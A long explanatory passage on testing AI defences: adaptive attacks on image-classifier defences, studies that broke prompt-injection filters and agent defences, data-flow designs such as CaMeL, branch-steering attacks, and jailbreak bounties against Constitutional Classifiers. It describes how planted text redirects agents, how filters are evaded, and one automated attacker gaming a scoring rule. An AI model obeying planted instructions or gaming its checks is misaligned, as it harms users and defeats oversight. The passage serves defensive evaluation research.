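By 2020 designers had taken much of this advice. They tested almost none of their new defences with adaptive attacks in 2017, a third in 2018, and nearly all by 2020. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues chose thirteen defences from leading conferences to cover a range of ideas, and substantially reduced the accuracy of every one. They reported all thirteen results, so they didn't pick the failures afterwards. Twelve of the design teams accepted that the attacks worked, and the other did not reply.

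Many of the original tests reused an adaptive attack built for an earlier defence. Others ran the search for an attack too briefly, or optimised the wrong quantity. With the wrong quantity, even a perfect search might have found no successful attack.

The measured accuracy of a defence called k-Winners-Take-All depended on both the type of attack and the number of steps it ran. At each layer, the network keeps only the largest values and sets the rest to zero. The designers intended this to destroy the gradient, because a tiny change in the image alters which values survive and makes the scores jump. They reported that the defence, combined with adversarial training, had 50.0% accuracy after attacks of 20 to 40 steps. Tramèr and colleagues smoothed out the jumps by averaging the gradient over 20,000 random changes around each image. After 100 steps of this attack, accuracy was 0.16%.

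Other defences try to detect attacked images. One such detector flagged an image if random noise easily changed the classifier's label or if the classifier was unusually confident, because existing attacks tended to produce one or the other. Its designers claimed that it caught 71.4% of attacks. Tramèr and colleagues then built attack images with ordinary confidence and ordinary sensitivity to noise, and the detector caught none of them, although it wrongly flagged some unaltered images.

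One defence's last stage took the exponential of each score and then the logarithm of the result. These operations cancel out mathematically, but they made the gradients numerically unstable. The defence broke when the team removed this stage, which its designers had not intended as protection.

No single attack would have broken all thirteen defences, and Tramèr and colleagues conclude that adaptive attacks can't be automated. So, at least in 2020, a regulator couldn't use a standard set of programs in place of a capable person who studies the defence. The attacks needed no new techniques, so the designers could have found them. Carlini and colleagues advise designers who have finished a defence to try as hard as possible to show that it doesn't work. That is hard for people who have spent months on the defence and want to publish it.

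### Twelve defences for language models

Researchers who turned to language models repeated most of these mistakes. Nasr and colleagues, who include staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, write that testing had become worse than it was for image classifiers a decade earlier. In October 2025 they published attacks on twelve defences, most of which were originally reported to keep attackers' success rates near zero.

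The team used four families of attack. The first follows gradients, as in the work on images, though this is unreliable for text because words can't change by tiny amounts. The second uses reinforcement learning, which trains an attacking model by rewarding it for progress. The third is search, in which a language model repeatedly rewrites the most promising attempts. The fourth relied on people, more than 500 of whom entered an online competition with $20,000 in prizes. The team chose the methods that seemed most likely to work against each defence.

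| Kind of defence | Defence | Success of the automated attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Wording added to the prompt | Spotlighting | above 95% |
| | Prompt Sandwiching | above 95% |
| | RPO | 98% |
| Training on known attacks | Circuit Breakers | 100% |
| | StruQ | 100% |
| | MetaSecAlign | 96% |
| Separate filter model | Protect AI | at least 90% |
| | PromptGuard | above 90% |
| | Model Armor | at least 90% |
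| | PIGuard | 71% |
| Hidden check | MELON | 95% |
| | Data Sentinel | over 80% accuracy on the attacker's task |

Most rows show the share of test scenarios in which at least one attempt worked. The search attack had up to 800 attempts at each scenario. The Data Sentinel row uses a different measure because the attacker in that test tried to make a model do one classification task when the user had requested another. Under attack, the model did the attacker's task about as accurately as it would have with no defence.

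As a group, people did at least as well as the programs. In the 29 scenarios that both attempted, at least one person in the competition always succeeded, while the search attack succeeded in 69%. This comparison favours the humans because it counts a success by any of hundreds of people but only a single run of the search attack. Only three people tried all 29 scenarios. The best succeeded in 75%, and the other two did worse than the search attack.

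Nasr and colleagues blame the earlier, misleading results on fixed lists of old attacks, generic attack programs not adapted to the defence, and small computing budgets. Their own data show how uninformative a fixed list can be. The standard attack from AgentDojo, a widely used test, never succeeded against GPT-5 Mini with no added defence, but the search attack succeeded in 75% of scenarios. A worthless defence added to this model could therefore have got a perfect score on the standard test.

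Several designers had also trained their defence on known attacks and then tested it on similar ones. Such a test is a poor guide to how well the defence resists attacks that the training didn't cover.

Tests of the MELON defence show how much an attacker gains from knowing how it works. MELON runs an AI agent a second time with a different, hidden instruction and flags an attack if the agent takes the same action again. On one model, the search attack succeeded in 76% of scenarios without any information about this mechanism and in 95% after the team gave it a full description.

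Results from automated attackers can also mislead testers. One attacker learned to score highly by repeating a phrase many times, which exploited the scoring rule without defeating the defence in any useful sense. The team checked the successful attacks by hand to exclude such cases.

Some of these defences still made attacks less successful. On GPT-5 Mini, Spotlighting reduced the search attack's success rate from 75% to 47%. In the competition, MELON cut the share of submissions that worked on one version of Gemini 2.5 Pro from 11.1% to 0.4%, though only for one pair of tasks, and it made no improvement with another model. PIGuard, the most resistant filter, was also one of the most disruptive. It lowered the share of ordinary tasks that Gemini 2.5 Pro completed from 74% to 39%.

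The team also left out an important group of designs, in which an agent settles on a plan before reading any outside text. Text planted in a web page can't change that plan, so the attacks would have failed in most of the scenarios. These agents can do fewer kinds of work, but because the study left them out, its results apply mainly to defences that need a model to recognise or ignore an attack.

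### Long runs and a convenient filter

In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, Deep, Emmons and colleagues (2026) tested defences against a persistent, adaptive attacker. In more than 20,000 attacks, an AI system tried to get a chatbot to reveal three secret codes in its system prompt. The attacker sent ten messages a round and built on whatever had partly worked. The team calls this prompt injection, although the attacker here is the user. They compared nine configurations, including one with no defence.

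Each answer received a score from 0 to 1. Every secret that appeared in it added 0.3, the chatbot's name added 0.1, and each long passage copied from the chatbot's instructions added 0.05. The leak rate is the share of attacks whose answers scored above zero.

After 25 rounds, or 250 attacks, several defences looked strong. One, which put security rules at both the beginning and the end of the prompt, had a leak rate of 0.4% and a worst score of 0.05. By round 277 its worst score was 0.95. Four other defences that the team tested individually also reached at least 0.9, the earliest in round 39. Scores stayed near zero for dozens or hundreds of rounds and then jumped, so a tester who stopped early would have had little warning.

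The paper's main recommendation is an output filter, written in ordinary program code, that blocks any answer containing text from the system prompt. The team attacked it 15,000 times, half of them with other defences also in place, and recorded no leaks. This is much weaker evidence than the number of attacks suggests, because the scoring program, like the filter, looked only for exact text and so could hardly find a leak that the filter had let through. An answer that gave a password in code, or spelled it out letter by letter, could have passed the filter and been counted as no leak.

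Rando and colleagues had warned of almost exactly this problem, in which a developer uses the judge as the filter and gets a perfect score. Deep and colleagues acknowledge the limitation near the end of their paper, but not in its opening summary. The team's company, Swept AI, sells security testing, and the paper recommends the company's product.

The team also combined all the defences except the output filter. Only 23 of 5,000 attacks caused a leak, and the worst scored 0.10, too low for even one secret to have appeared word for word. Defences that had failed separately held up much better together, unless the attacker extracted secrets in a form the scoring missed.

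Combined defences have done less well in studies where the attacks were designed for the combination. *Adversarial Example Defenses* (2017) found that groups of image defences were not significantly stronger than their individual members. Nasr and colleagues got past several language-model filters at once. A developer who combines defences should therefore test them together, against an attacker who knows which defences are used.

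### When the attacker gets smarter

By the autumn of 2026, the newest models had become hard to attack with older methods. Fewer than 1% of the attacks that people devised in a large public competition worked on recent Gemini models. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, a Google DeepMind report from November, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) asked whether this meant the problem was solved.

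They created 100 scenarios in which a model uses software tools for a task, such as booking a tutor. The attacker plants text in the last tool result the model reads. An attack succeeds if the model then makes a specific tool call unrelated to the task, with essentially every detail correct. The attacker is a group of 16 AI agents that share notes and a limit of 320 attempts per scenario.

The report measures the attack resistance rate, the share of scenarios in which every attempt fails. It equals 100% minus the attack success rate. The figures below count only the first 150 attempts.

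| Defending model | Resistance when Gemini 3.6 Flash attacks | Resistance when Gemini 4 Argon attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 17% | 3% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 79% | 31% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 76% | 34% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 100% | 87% |
| Kimi K3 | 9% | 5% |
| GLM-5.3 | 8% | 1% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 6% | 1% |
| Mean | 42% | 23% |

Every model resisted less when the stronger model attacked. Gemini 4 Argon is the most instructive case. Three weaker attackers each made about 15,000 attempts on it, 150 in each of 100 scenarios, and all failed. The stronger attacker used the same method and succeeded in 13 scenarios. With all 320 attempts, it succeeded in 34.

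Attackers also benefit from experience. In the main experiments, the agents worked from a fixed collection of strategies. When Gemini 4 Argon could add each success to the collection and reuse it in later scenarios, Gemini 3.8 Flash's resistance fell from 34% to 5%. An evaluation that makes the attacker start afresh every time may therefore overstate how well a system will resist someone who has already broken into similar ones.

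These rates don't describe the commercial products. Kurakin and colleagues switched off the protections that Google runs outside its Gemini models. They also gave the attacker harmless goals, to test whether a model would follow planted instructions at all. A model might refuse a plainly malicious instruction planted the same way. In a smaller experiment on AgentDojo, they left the outside protections on for Gemini 3.6 Flash, and a weaker attacker with 25 attempts succeeded in 6 of 80 scenarios. The tasks, the attacker and the number of attempts were all different, so it isn't clear how much of the improvement came from the protections.

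Defence has also improved. When each Gemini model attacked a copy of itself, the resistance rates from the oldest model to the newest were 17%, 82%, 73% and 87%. On this test, at least, Google's models have improved at resisting attacks roughly as fast as at making them. That doesn't help the owner of an older model, which stays the same while attackers move to newer ones.

### Is an unlimited attacker a fair test?

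Carlini and colleagues agree that a threat model should place reasonable limits on what an attacker can do, but within those limits they want testers to assume an "infinitely thorough" attacker who spends whatever time the best attack requires. A designer could object that this demands too much, because engineers rate a safe for 15 or 30 minutes of work and accept that it would eventually open.

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* argues against artificially limiting an attacker's computing power. It says a defence is not more robust just because attacking it takes ten seconds instead of one. Nasr and colleagues similarly set out to test whether defences work, rather than how hard they are to break. They accept that a defence can rely on the amount of computation an attack needs, as a cipher does, but not if a cluster of ordinary graphics processors could break it in a day.

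The objection is partly right. The chatbot with security rules at both ends of its prompt withstood more than 2,700 messages before it revealed its secrets, and a company that monitors accounts would probably notice a user who kept asking for them. Real attackers may also see less than the researchers did. Nasr and colleagues let their search attack use the filters' confidence scores, which a company needn't reveal. *Beware the Black-Box* (2020) tests nine image defences against adaptive black-box attackers of varying strength, to see whether defences that fail against attackers with full access can still work against weaker ones.

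Attackers with modest resources could break most of the defences that failed. Carlini and Wagner's attacks took at most a few minutes per image. In the scenarios where the search attack beat Gemini 2.5 Pro, it typically needed 13 attempts with no defence, 14 with Spotlighting or Prompt Sandwiching, and 46 with PIGuard. An attacker could do any of these in an afternoon. The designers had tested their defences with attacks that were too weak, and their claims would have been true only for attackers with unrealistically small budgets.

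Stating a limit on the attacker's budget is informative when a defence is good enough for the budget to affect the result. Gemini 4 Argon's resistance was 87% after 150 attempts and 66% after 320, and a customer would learn much more from those figures than from a statement that someone had broken the model. The developer would also have to name the attacking model, because resistance after 150 attempts was 100% against each of the three weaker attackers.

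## What can be proved about an AI system under attack?

Failed attacks can't rule out a better attacker, as the tests of Gemini 4 Argon showed, but a proof can for some narrow properties. For an image classifier, researchers can calculate a certificate, a proof or statistical guarantee that no attack in a defined set will change the answer. For an AI agent, engineers can surround the language model with ordinary software that blocks certain actions whatever the model writes.

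### A vote among noisy copies

Randomized smoothing produces certificates even for large neural networks. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) proved exactly how much protection it gives.

A program makes many copies of a photograph, adds fresh random noise to every pixel of each copy, classifies them all and returns the most common label. The noise follows a bell curve whose spread, σ, the designers choose. An attacker's change is usually much smaller than the noise, so noisy copies of the altered photograph look much like noisy copies of the original, and each label's share of the votes can't change much.

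Suppose there are only two labels, and the winner gets a share p of the vote among all possible noisy copies. The attacker then alters the photograph by a distance r, the square root of the sum of the squared changes to its pixel values. How much the vote shifts depends on the classifier, and nobody understands a large neural network well enough to predict the shift. So Cohen and colleagues look for the worst possible classifier that still gives the winner a share of p on the original photograph. That classifier separates the two labels with a flat boundary at right angles to the attacker's change.

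The rest is a calculation with the bell curve. Let Φ(z) be the share of the curve that lies below a point z standard deviations above its centre, and let Φ⁻¹ be the reverse calculation. For the winner to get a share p, the flat boundary has to lie σ × Φ⁻¹(p) away from the photograph. After the attacker moves the photograph a distance r towards the boundary, the winner's share is

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ),

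which stays above one half as long as r is less than σ × Φ⁻¹(p). Every other classifier with the same p does at least as well, so no change smaller than this radius can alter the answer. If σ is 0.5 and p is at least 0.99, then Φ⁻¹(0.99) is 2.326 and the radius is 0.5 × 2.326, or about 1.16. (With more than two labels, the radius is σ/2 × (Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(q)), where q is the runner-up's share.)

The program can't classify every possible noisy copy, so it estimates p from a sample. Cohen and colleagues used 100 copies to identify the likely winner, then counted its votes among 100,000 new copies. They used that count to calculate a lower bound on p that had at most a 0.1% chance of being too high. About 99,100 votes are enough for a bound of 0.99.

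The theorem assumes nothing about the classifier or the attacker's computing power, whereas a cryptographic reduction depends on some problem being hard to solve. But the certified radii are small. On ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, the best smoothed classifiers gave the correct label with a certified radius of at least 0.5 for 49% of photographs, at least 1.0 for 37%, and at least 3.0 for 12%. Larger radii need more noise, which makes photographs harder to recognise, so the classifiers that achieved these results correctly labelled only 67%, 57% and 44% of unaltered photographs, respectively.

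### What a certificate leaves out

Pixel values in these calculations run from 0 to 1. According to Cohen and colleagues, a change of length 1.0 could alter 1,000 pixels by 8 steps each on the usual scale of 0 to 255. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values. Changing all of them by 8 steps, a common limit in research on attacks, produces a change of length about 12. People would barely notice it, but it is ten times the length that the certificate in the example covers. Rotating a photograph slightly also changes many values.

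Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position: Certified Robustness Does Not (Yet) Imply Model Security* that people make a more basic mistake when they take a certificate as proof that the label is correct. A certificate guarantees only that similar images get the same label. If an attacker altered the photograph before the program saw it, the program may certify the attacker's label. Even a classifier that ignores its input and always gives the same label 75% of the vote would certify every image.

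Published accuracy figures avoid this problem because the testers know the right labels and count only correct answers. Someone using the classifier doesn't know the labels, so they can see that a photograph has a radius of 1.16 but not whether the classifier labeled it correctly.

The sample can also be misleading. The chance of this is limited to 0.1% for each run, so an attacker who can submit thousands of altered photographs might well get a false certificate. Attackers can also aim for a near tie, which makes the program decline to answer. That may be all they want, even though it doesn't break the guarantee.

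Cullen and colleagues accept that some protection is better than none, but fear that the word "guarantee" will make users neglect other measures, so that certificates become "security theater". This is a complaint about advertising, and a claim that stated the distance, the radius and the share of photographs would answer it. More discouragingly, they wrote in 2025, six years after Cohen and colleagues' results, that certified regions were still often too small to rule out changes that people can't see, and that the research remained far from practical use.

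### Certificates for text

Attempts to do the same for language models have struggled because there is no useful measure of a small change to text. *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (2026) explains that text consists of discrete symbols, so you can't add a little Gaussian noise to it. The paper proposes omitting random parts of the prompt instead.

SmoothLLM, an earlier defence, changes random characters. It makes several copies of a prompt, alters some characters in each, and goes with the majority of the results. Suppose each altered copy has a probability α of failing to jailbreak the model. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) gives the probability that at least half of N copies fail as

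Σ C(N, t) × αᵗ × (1 − α)ᴺ⁻ᵗ, summed from t = N/2 (rounded up) to N,

where C(N, t) is the number of ways to choose t copies out of N. With ten copies and α = 0.8, the defence works 99.4% of the time. With α = 0.4 it works only 37% of the time, which is slightly worse than using a single altered copy.

The guarantee therefore depends on α. To calculate it, SmoothLLM's designers assumed that a jailbreak always fails once k of its characters have changed. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) reports that this rarely holds in practice. In its experiments, success rates fell gradually as more characters changed, instead of dropping to zero. The paper uses a weaker assumption, that a jailbreak with k altered characters fails with at least a certain probability, which it estimates from data on known attacks.

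This is more realistic, but an adaptive attacker can look for a jailbreak that survives more typing errors than the known ones. SmoothLLM's certificate covers only jailbreaks that behave as its designers expected, whereas Cohen and colleagues' theorem covers every change within the radius, including those nobody has thought of.

Researchers still publish such methods, including *Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing* (2026). But even a flawless certificate for prompts with, for example, up to ten altered characters would have limited value, because a person can ask the same dangerous question in completely different words, and adding "not" to a harmless question can reverse its meaning.

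### Controlling where data can go

It is easier to guarantee what an AI agent won't do than what a model won't write. The best-known example is CaMeL, a defence against prompt injection that Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025. Willison (2025) explains in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* how it works and why his own earlier design was not enough.

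Willison had proposed using two language models. A privileged model reads only the user's request and selects which tools to use, such as email or a calendar. A quarantined model reads untrusted text but has no tools. The privileged model handles that text only through labels such as "summary 1", so instructions planted in the text cannot reach it.

The flaw appears when a user asks the agent to find Bob's address in the last email and send him a reminder. The quarantined model extracts the address, but planted text can make it return the attacker's instead. The agent then carries out the steps the user wanted but sends the reminder to the wrong person.

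In CaMeL, the privileged model turns the request into a short computer program before any model reads the email. Separate, ordinary software called the interpreter runs the program and records where every value came from. It marks the address as untrusted because it came from an email. Before sending anything, the interpreter checks a policy, which might allow messages to known contacts and require the user's approval for any other address.

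Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, set out the rules that systems of this kind use. Each piece of data has a list of people who may read it, and anything derived from several pieces can go only to people on all of their lists. If Ana, Ben and Cleo may read one document and Ben, Cleo and Dev may read another, only Ben and Cleo may receive a summary of both. For a message derived from data d₁, d₂ and so on, the rule is

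recipients ⊆ readers(d₁) ∩ readers(d₂) ∩ …

The interpreter can enforce this without analyzing the message's meaning. Disguising the data doesn't help an attacker either, because summaries, translations and coded versions of it all inherit the same restrictions.

The guarantee depends on correct labels and sensible policies. Kolluri and colleagues also assume that the user, the privileged model and the tools are trustworthy. CaMeL therefore offers no protection against jailbreaks, where the user is the attacker. It also does not stop planted text from corrupting a summary that the user reads and believes. Tallam and Miller (2025) add in *Operationalizing CaMeL* that the design does not address side channels, which reveal information indirectly, for example through timing.

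### The cost in completed tasks

Estimates of how many tasks a system can still complete with this protection vary widely. *Prompt Injection 2.0* (2025) reports the most favourable result, with CaMeL completing 77% of the tasks in the AgentDojo test, compared with 84% for an undefended system. *SecureClaw* (2026), which presents a rival defence, tested an adapted version of CaMeL on the same tasks. That version blocked all 629 attacks but completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks, compared with 59 for the rival defence.

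*AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) presents 60 tasks that force an agent to change its plan, for example because a website requires a login first. With each of four language models, CaMeL let no attack through and completed no tasks. Three of those models completed more than half of the tasks when they had no defence. A system that does nothing would get the same scores as CaMeL, so the absence of successful attacks here is no evidence in its favour. CaMeL's privileged model has to write its whole program before it sees any data. AgentDojo hardly tests whether that is a problem, because only 6 of its 97 tasks require a new plan.

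Kolluri and colleagues think such comparisons are unfair. Companies that deploy agents usually make them ask a person before doing anything consequential, but the undefended agents in these tests never have to wait for permission. A system that tracks data can act alone whenever the policy allows it, and needs a person only when the policy doesn't. Kolluri and colleagues' agent, Prudentia, can also ask the user to vouch for untrusted data. If an email contains ten errands, the user approves the email once instead of approving ten actions.

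This saves time, but it makes the user responsible for spotting planted text. Willison warns that people who are constantly asked for approval start approving everything. If a tired user approves the attacker's email, the software will still have enforced its policy perfectly.

Agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen are harder still, because nobody can predict what will appear. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) had the privileged model write plans with about 40 branches to cover possibilities such as a page that opens with a cookie notice. They report that the system kept up to 57% of a leading model's performance. That figure counts a task as complete if any of five attempts succeeded. The system completed 28% of the same tasks when given a single attempt.

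### Attacks that follow the plan

Branches in the plan give the attacker a new target. Planted material can't add a step to the plan, but it can mislead the quarantined model about what is on the screen, so the agent takes a harmful branch the plan already contains. Foerster and colleagues call this branch steering. They tried to detect it by comparing several sources of information about the screen, but attacks got past those checks. Their version of CaMeL left out CaMeL's data policies because a click on a screen has no fixed meaning that a policy could refer to.

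Zingrillo, Foerster and colleagues (2026) found in *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* that branch steering attacks succeeded in 89.5% of cases against a plain two-model design. Their remedy, COBRA, fixes in advance which websites and tools each branch may use and with what values. Separate software then checks the computer's outgoing requests rather than the agent's clicks. None of 199 attacks succeeded against COBRA, which completed 97% as many ordinary tasks as the plain design.

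The finding of zero successful attacks is less impressive than it looks, because Zingrillo and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if its harmful action violated the limits in force, which COBRA is designed to prevent. The result shows that the enforcement software worked, but it can't show that the limits were well chosen. The privileged model writes those limits and can make mistakes.

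### Checking the proof by machine

CaMeL's designers gave reasons why it should be secure, but *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) describes its security as "argued by design rather than proved". With help from AI models, Dongol wrote proofs of what defences of this kind guarantee in a simplified model of an agent, and checked every step with Isabelle, a proof-checking program.

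Defining security was again the hard part. Dongol compares the agent with an imaginary one that follows the same plan under the same controls but never obeys planted text. The agent is secure if an attacker who can use it to tell two possible secrets apart could also do so with the imaginary agent. A stricter definition, under which nothing the attacker receives may depend on the user's private data, would rule out an assistant that answers meeting requests with the user's free times.

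Suppose an agent looks up an account number, then reads and summarises an email. Text in the email could make the agent request a web address that contains the account number. The definition counts this as a leak because the imaginary agent would never request a web page during this task. Dongol proves that the leak is impossible if, as soon as the agent reads anything untrusted, the software permanently withdraws every tool that planted text could make the agent call. The theorem holds for every plan, whichever text the model follows.

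It also holds only if each piece of planted text can trigger at most one action, the attacker can't observe timing, and the secrets don't affect when the model obeys. Nothing prevents a real language model from violating the last condition. The theory doesn't cover planted text that makes an agent delete files without revealing anything.

Dongol also analysed small agents with labels like CaMeL's. One was secure whatever the quarantined model did, but only because it refused to send even the legitimate reply. It still leaked if the attacker could see the refused requests. Another agent sent either 1 or 0, depending on the quarantined model's answer to a question. Both numbers are public, so every message passed the check, but planted text could make the choice between them depend on the user's private notes. CaMeL has a stricter mode that should close this channel, but Dongol leaves that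 mode to future work.

Dongol points out a gap in the definition itself. Suppose an assistant is meant to tell anyone who guesses a password whether the guess is right, and planted text makes it send the whole password. This satisfies the definition, because an attacker could already have told any two passwords apart by guessing one of them. As with the early definitions of encryption, a proof could therefore be correct even though the system was insecure. Dongol offers a stricter version that rules out the password leak.

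### Why advice is different

The claim "This document never reaches an address outside the company" is precise enough to prove because the document has a label, the company's addresses are on a list, and every message has to pass through one checkpoint. Engineers still have to make sure that the real system has no other way out, such as the one Spectre exploited, which seL4's proof didn't cover.

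There is nothing similar to check for the claim "The chatbot never gives harmful advice." Blocking everything derived from dangerous knowledge, as a developer might with a confidential document, would block every answer, including harmless ones such as soup recipes, because a chatbot's answers all come from the same parameters. Developers can prove narrower claims, such as that no answer contains a particular password word for word. Deep and colleagues' output filter enforces this sort of rule.

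A developer can prove some claims about a system's content by restricting what it can write. If a bank's chatbot can only choose among 200 replies that the bank's staff have approved, no customer will get instructions for making a nerve agent from it, whatever they type. Designs that resist prompt injection similarly limit what a system can do. Willison (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, discusses a collection of such designs by researchers from IBM, Google, Microsoft and elsewhere, who deliberately prevent their agents from solving arbitrary tasks. Most people use a general chatbot because it can attempt almost anything they ask. Evidence about whether such a chatbot gives harmful advice still has to come from people who try to get it.

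## What do hours of red teaming show?

Companies that pay people to attack a chatbot often report how long those people tried, as in "no universal jailbreak in 3,000 hours." Nobody has set rules for what red teamers must be told about the system or which time counts toward the total. Safes are also rated by how long they resist attack, but their testers get the safe's drawings and count only the minutes when a tool is touching it.

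### Ten questions and no winner

The best-documented case is Constitutional Classifiers, a safeguard that Anthropic developed to stop its Claude models from helping people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. One filter screens the user's message, and another screens the answer as the model generates it and can stop it partway. Anthropic trained both filters on examples that a language model generated from a "constitution", a list of permitted and forbidden subjects.

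*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes a private test of an early version of the classifiers. Anthropic invited 405 of 800 applicants, from university professors to motivated newcomers, through HackerOne, a company that runs bug bounties. They could earn up to $15,000 for finding one jailbreak that made Claude 3.5 Sonnet answer ten forbidden questions. An answer passed if its score for detail was at least half the average score of a model without safeguards.

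None of the 113 reports passed on all ten questions, though nine passed on more than six. When answers had to be as detailed as the unguarded model's, no report passed on more than five.

Whether anybody found a universal jailbreak depends on how many questions the method had to answer. Sharma and colleagues define a universal jailbreak as one that reliably works on "the vast majority" of questions in a domain, but a report had to answer all ten to count. If seven had been enough, there would have been nine universal jailbreaks at the half-detail standard. Willison was disappointed by this goal because a jailbreak that worked on only some of the questions would still have revealed worrying gaps.

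Sharma and colleagues answer that making such a weapon takes many steps, and a novice needs reliable help with nearly all of them. Their most successful participant got fully detailed answers to six of the ten questions. If an attacker has a 60% chance of getting detailed help with each of ten independent steps, the chance of getting it for all ten is 0.6¹⁰, about 0.6%. The real chance is probably higher, because someone stuck on one step can try another jailbreak or a library. Sharma and colleagues present their own version of this calculation only as an illustration. They also think the best reports mostly exploited the scoring by collecting points for harmless technical detail.

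One report seemed to succeed on every question. A software error had let participants receive up to 128 more tokens (words or parts of words) after a classifier flagged an answer. Anthropic didn't count the report because the classifiers had worked. That is reasonable in a study of classifiers, but an attacker can exploit a failure in any part of the system.

The number of hours is also an estimate. Sharma and colleagues put it at 4,720, with a 90% confidence interval from 3,242 to 7,417. The "over 3,000" in their paper's summary reflects the low end of that range. They divided the usage logs into short periods, counted those in which each participant was active, and adjusted the total using participants' own reports of their hours. Without that adjustment, the estimate would leave out time spent thinking away from the computer and include time when a script was left running overnight.

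The red-teamed version also refused about 44% of the ordinary traffic on Claude's website, so it could not have been sold as a product. Anthropic then built a version that increased refusals by only 0.38 percentage points. In a test with 10,000 machine-written jailbreaks, 86% succeeded without the filters and 4.4% with them. But the test used a fixed set of attacks, and people had not yet had a chance to study the new version.

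### The public gets through

On February 3, 2025, Anthropic opened a demonstration to the public for a week. According to Anthropic's announcement, also titled *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), nobody passed all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants did so on the sixth and seventh. Anthropic judged one of the four jailbreaks universal and another borderline, and paid the four participants a total of $55,000.

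| | Private test | Public challenge |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 183 active | 339 |
| Estimated hours | 4,720 | 3,700 |
| Questions | ten, on several kinds of weapon | eight, on chemical weapons |
| Feedback | usually one retry, after learning which answers had passed | automatic grading during the attack |
| Top prize | $15,000 | $20,000 |
| Universal jailbreaks | none | one, and one borderline case |

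These results are compatible because the test conditions differed. Participants in the private test faced filters that Anthropic had tuned to refuse a lot. The public probably faced the newer version or something close to it, since that version also dealt with chemical weapons. The public also had a grader that immediately told them whether an answer was detailed enough, which Anthropic points out a criminal could learn only by trying to follow the instructions. Anthropic also left the filters unchanged all week, whereas in normal use it could have investigated people who repeatedly triggered them and fixed the weaknesses those people found.

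Luck may have contributed as well. If universal jailbreaks turn up at random, at the public challenge's rate of one per 3,700 hours, the probability of finding none in a 4,720-hour test is e^(−4720/3700), or about 28%. So the private test could easily have ended without a winner even if both groups had attacked the same system under the same rules.

### Four versions compared

Anthropic later redesigned the filters. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) explain in *Constitutional Classifiers++* that an attacker could exploit the old output filter because it checked answers without the questions. The new design checks both together. To save money, the last two versions run a cheap check on all traffic and send only suspicious exchanges to a stronger filter. The final version refused 0.05% of ordinary traffic.

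Participants in new bounties tried to get answers to eight questions. Cunningham and colleagues call a jailbreak "high-risk" if it passes on more than five of them at the half-detail standard. In the table, "universal" means it passed on all eight.

| Version | Attempts | High-risk jailbreaks | High-risk per 100,000 attempts | Universal jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old design | 695,000 | 13 | 1.9 | 4 |
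| Question and answer together | 226,000 | 2 | 0.9 | 1 |
| Two-stage | 569,000 | 5 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Final | 198,000 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |

The final version did best, with one high-risk jailbreak found in an estimated 1,736 hours. But one jailbreak is too few to show that it is better than the two-stage version. At the two-stage version's rate, 198,000 attempts would produce 1.7 high-risk jailbreaks on average, and one or none about 48% of the time. Even at the old design's rate, they would produce one or none about 12% of the time.

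In the bounties for the last two versions, Anthropic also replaced four of the eight questions, gave participants sample questions with the scoring criteria, and raised the top reward to $35,000. Better-informed and better-paid attackers should find more jailbreaks, which makes the low rates more impressive. But Anthropic cut the rewards for jailbreaks that worked on fewer questions, so people with a partial jailbreak had less reason to finish and submit it.

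The single high-risk jailbreak of the final version took 30 hours to find. The system's 1,700 hours of red teaming include the time of everyone who failed, so that total is a better guide than 30 hours to how long a randomly chosen participant would need. A criminal as skilled as the person who succeeded may need closer to 30 hours.

Cunningham and colleagues note that in every other version someone found a first high-risk jailbreak in less than 30 hours. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the fastest of 13 discoveries will usually take less time than a single discovery, even if the two systems are equally hard to break.

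Bounty participants can also miss attacks that specialists find. They found no universal jailbreaks of the two-stage version in 569,000 attempts, but experts working outside the bounty found some.

### From ten minutes to seven hours

The AI Security Institute, a British government body that tests leading models, reports how long its experts take to find a universal jailbreak. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) compares two systems released six months apart. Getting answers about the misuse of biology took the experts about ten minutes on the first system and more than seven hours on the second. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* called this a "roughly 40-fold improvement".

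On the first system, the tester found and applied a jailbreak that was already public, so the ten minutes don't include the work of inventing it. On the second, the tester had to develop a new one. The system had clearly improved, since known attacks no longer sufficed, but the factor of 40 is the time needed to invent one jailbreak divided by the time needed to look up another.

The two systems weren't typical either. The institute found that basic, widely available jailbreaks still worked on some other recent systems. Davies (2025), who heads the institute's red team, reports in the talk *State of Jailbreaks* that one model took about five hours to break for biological misuse and about ten minutes for other harmful requests. Across different companies' latest models, the time ranged from about 30 minutes to five hours. Davies attributes such differences mainly to how much a company has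 invested in safeguards, because more capable models were only slightly harder to attack.

Davies calls attack time "a pretty rough metric" and says the institute is working on better ones. Still, the team found a universal jailbreak in every system it tested.

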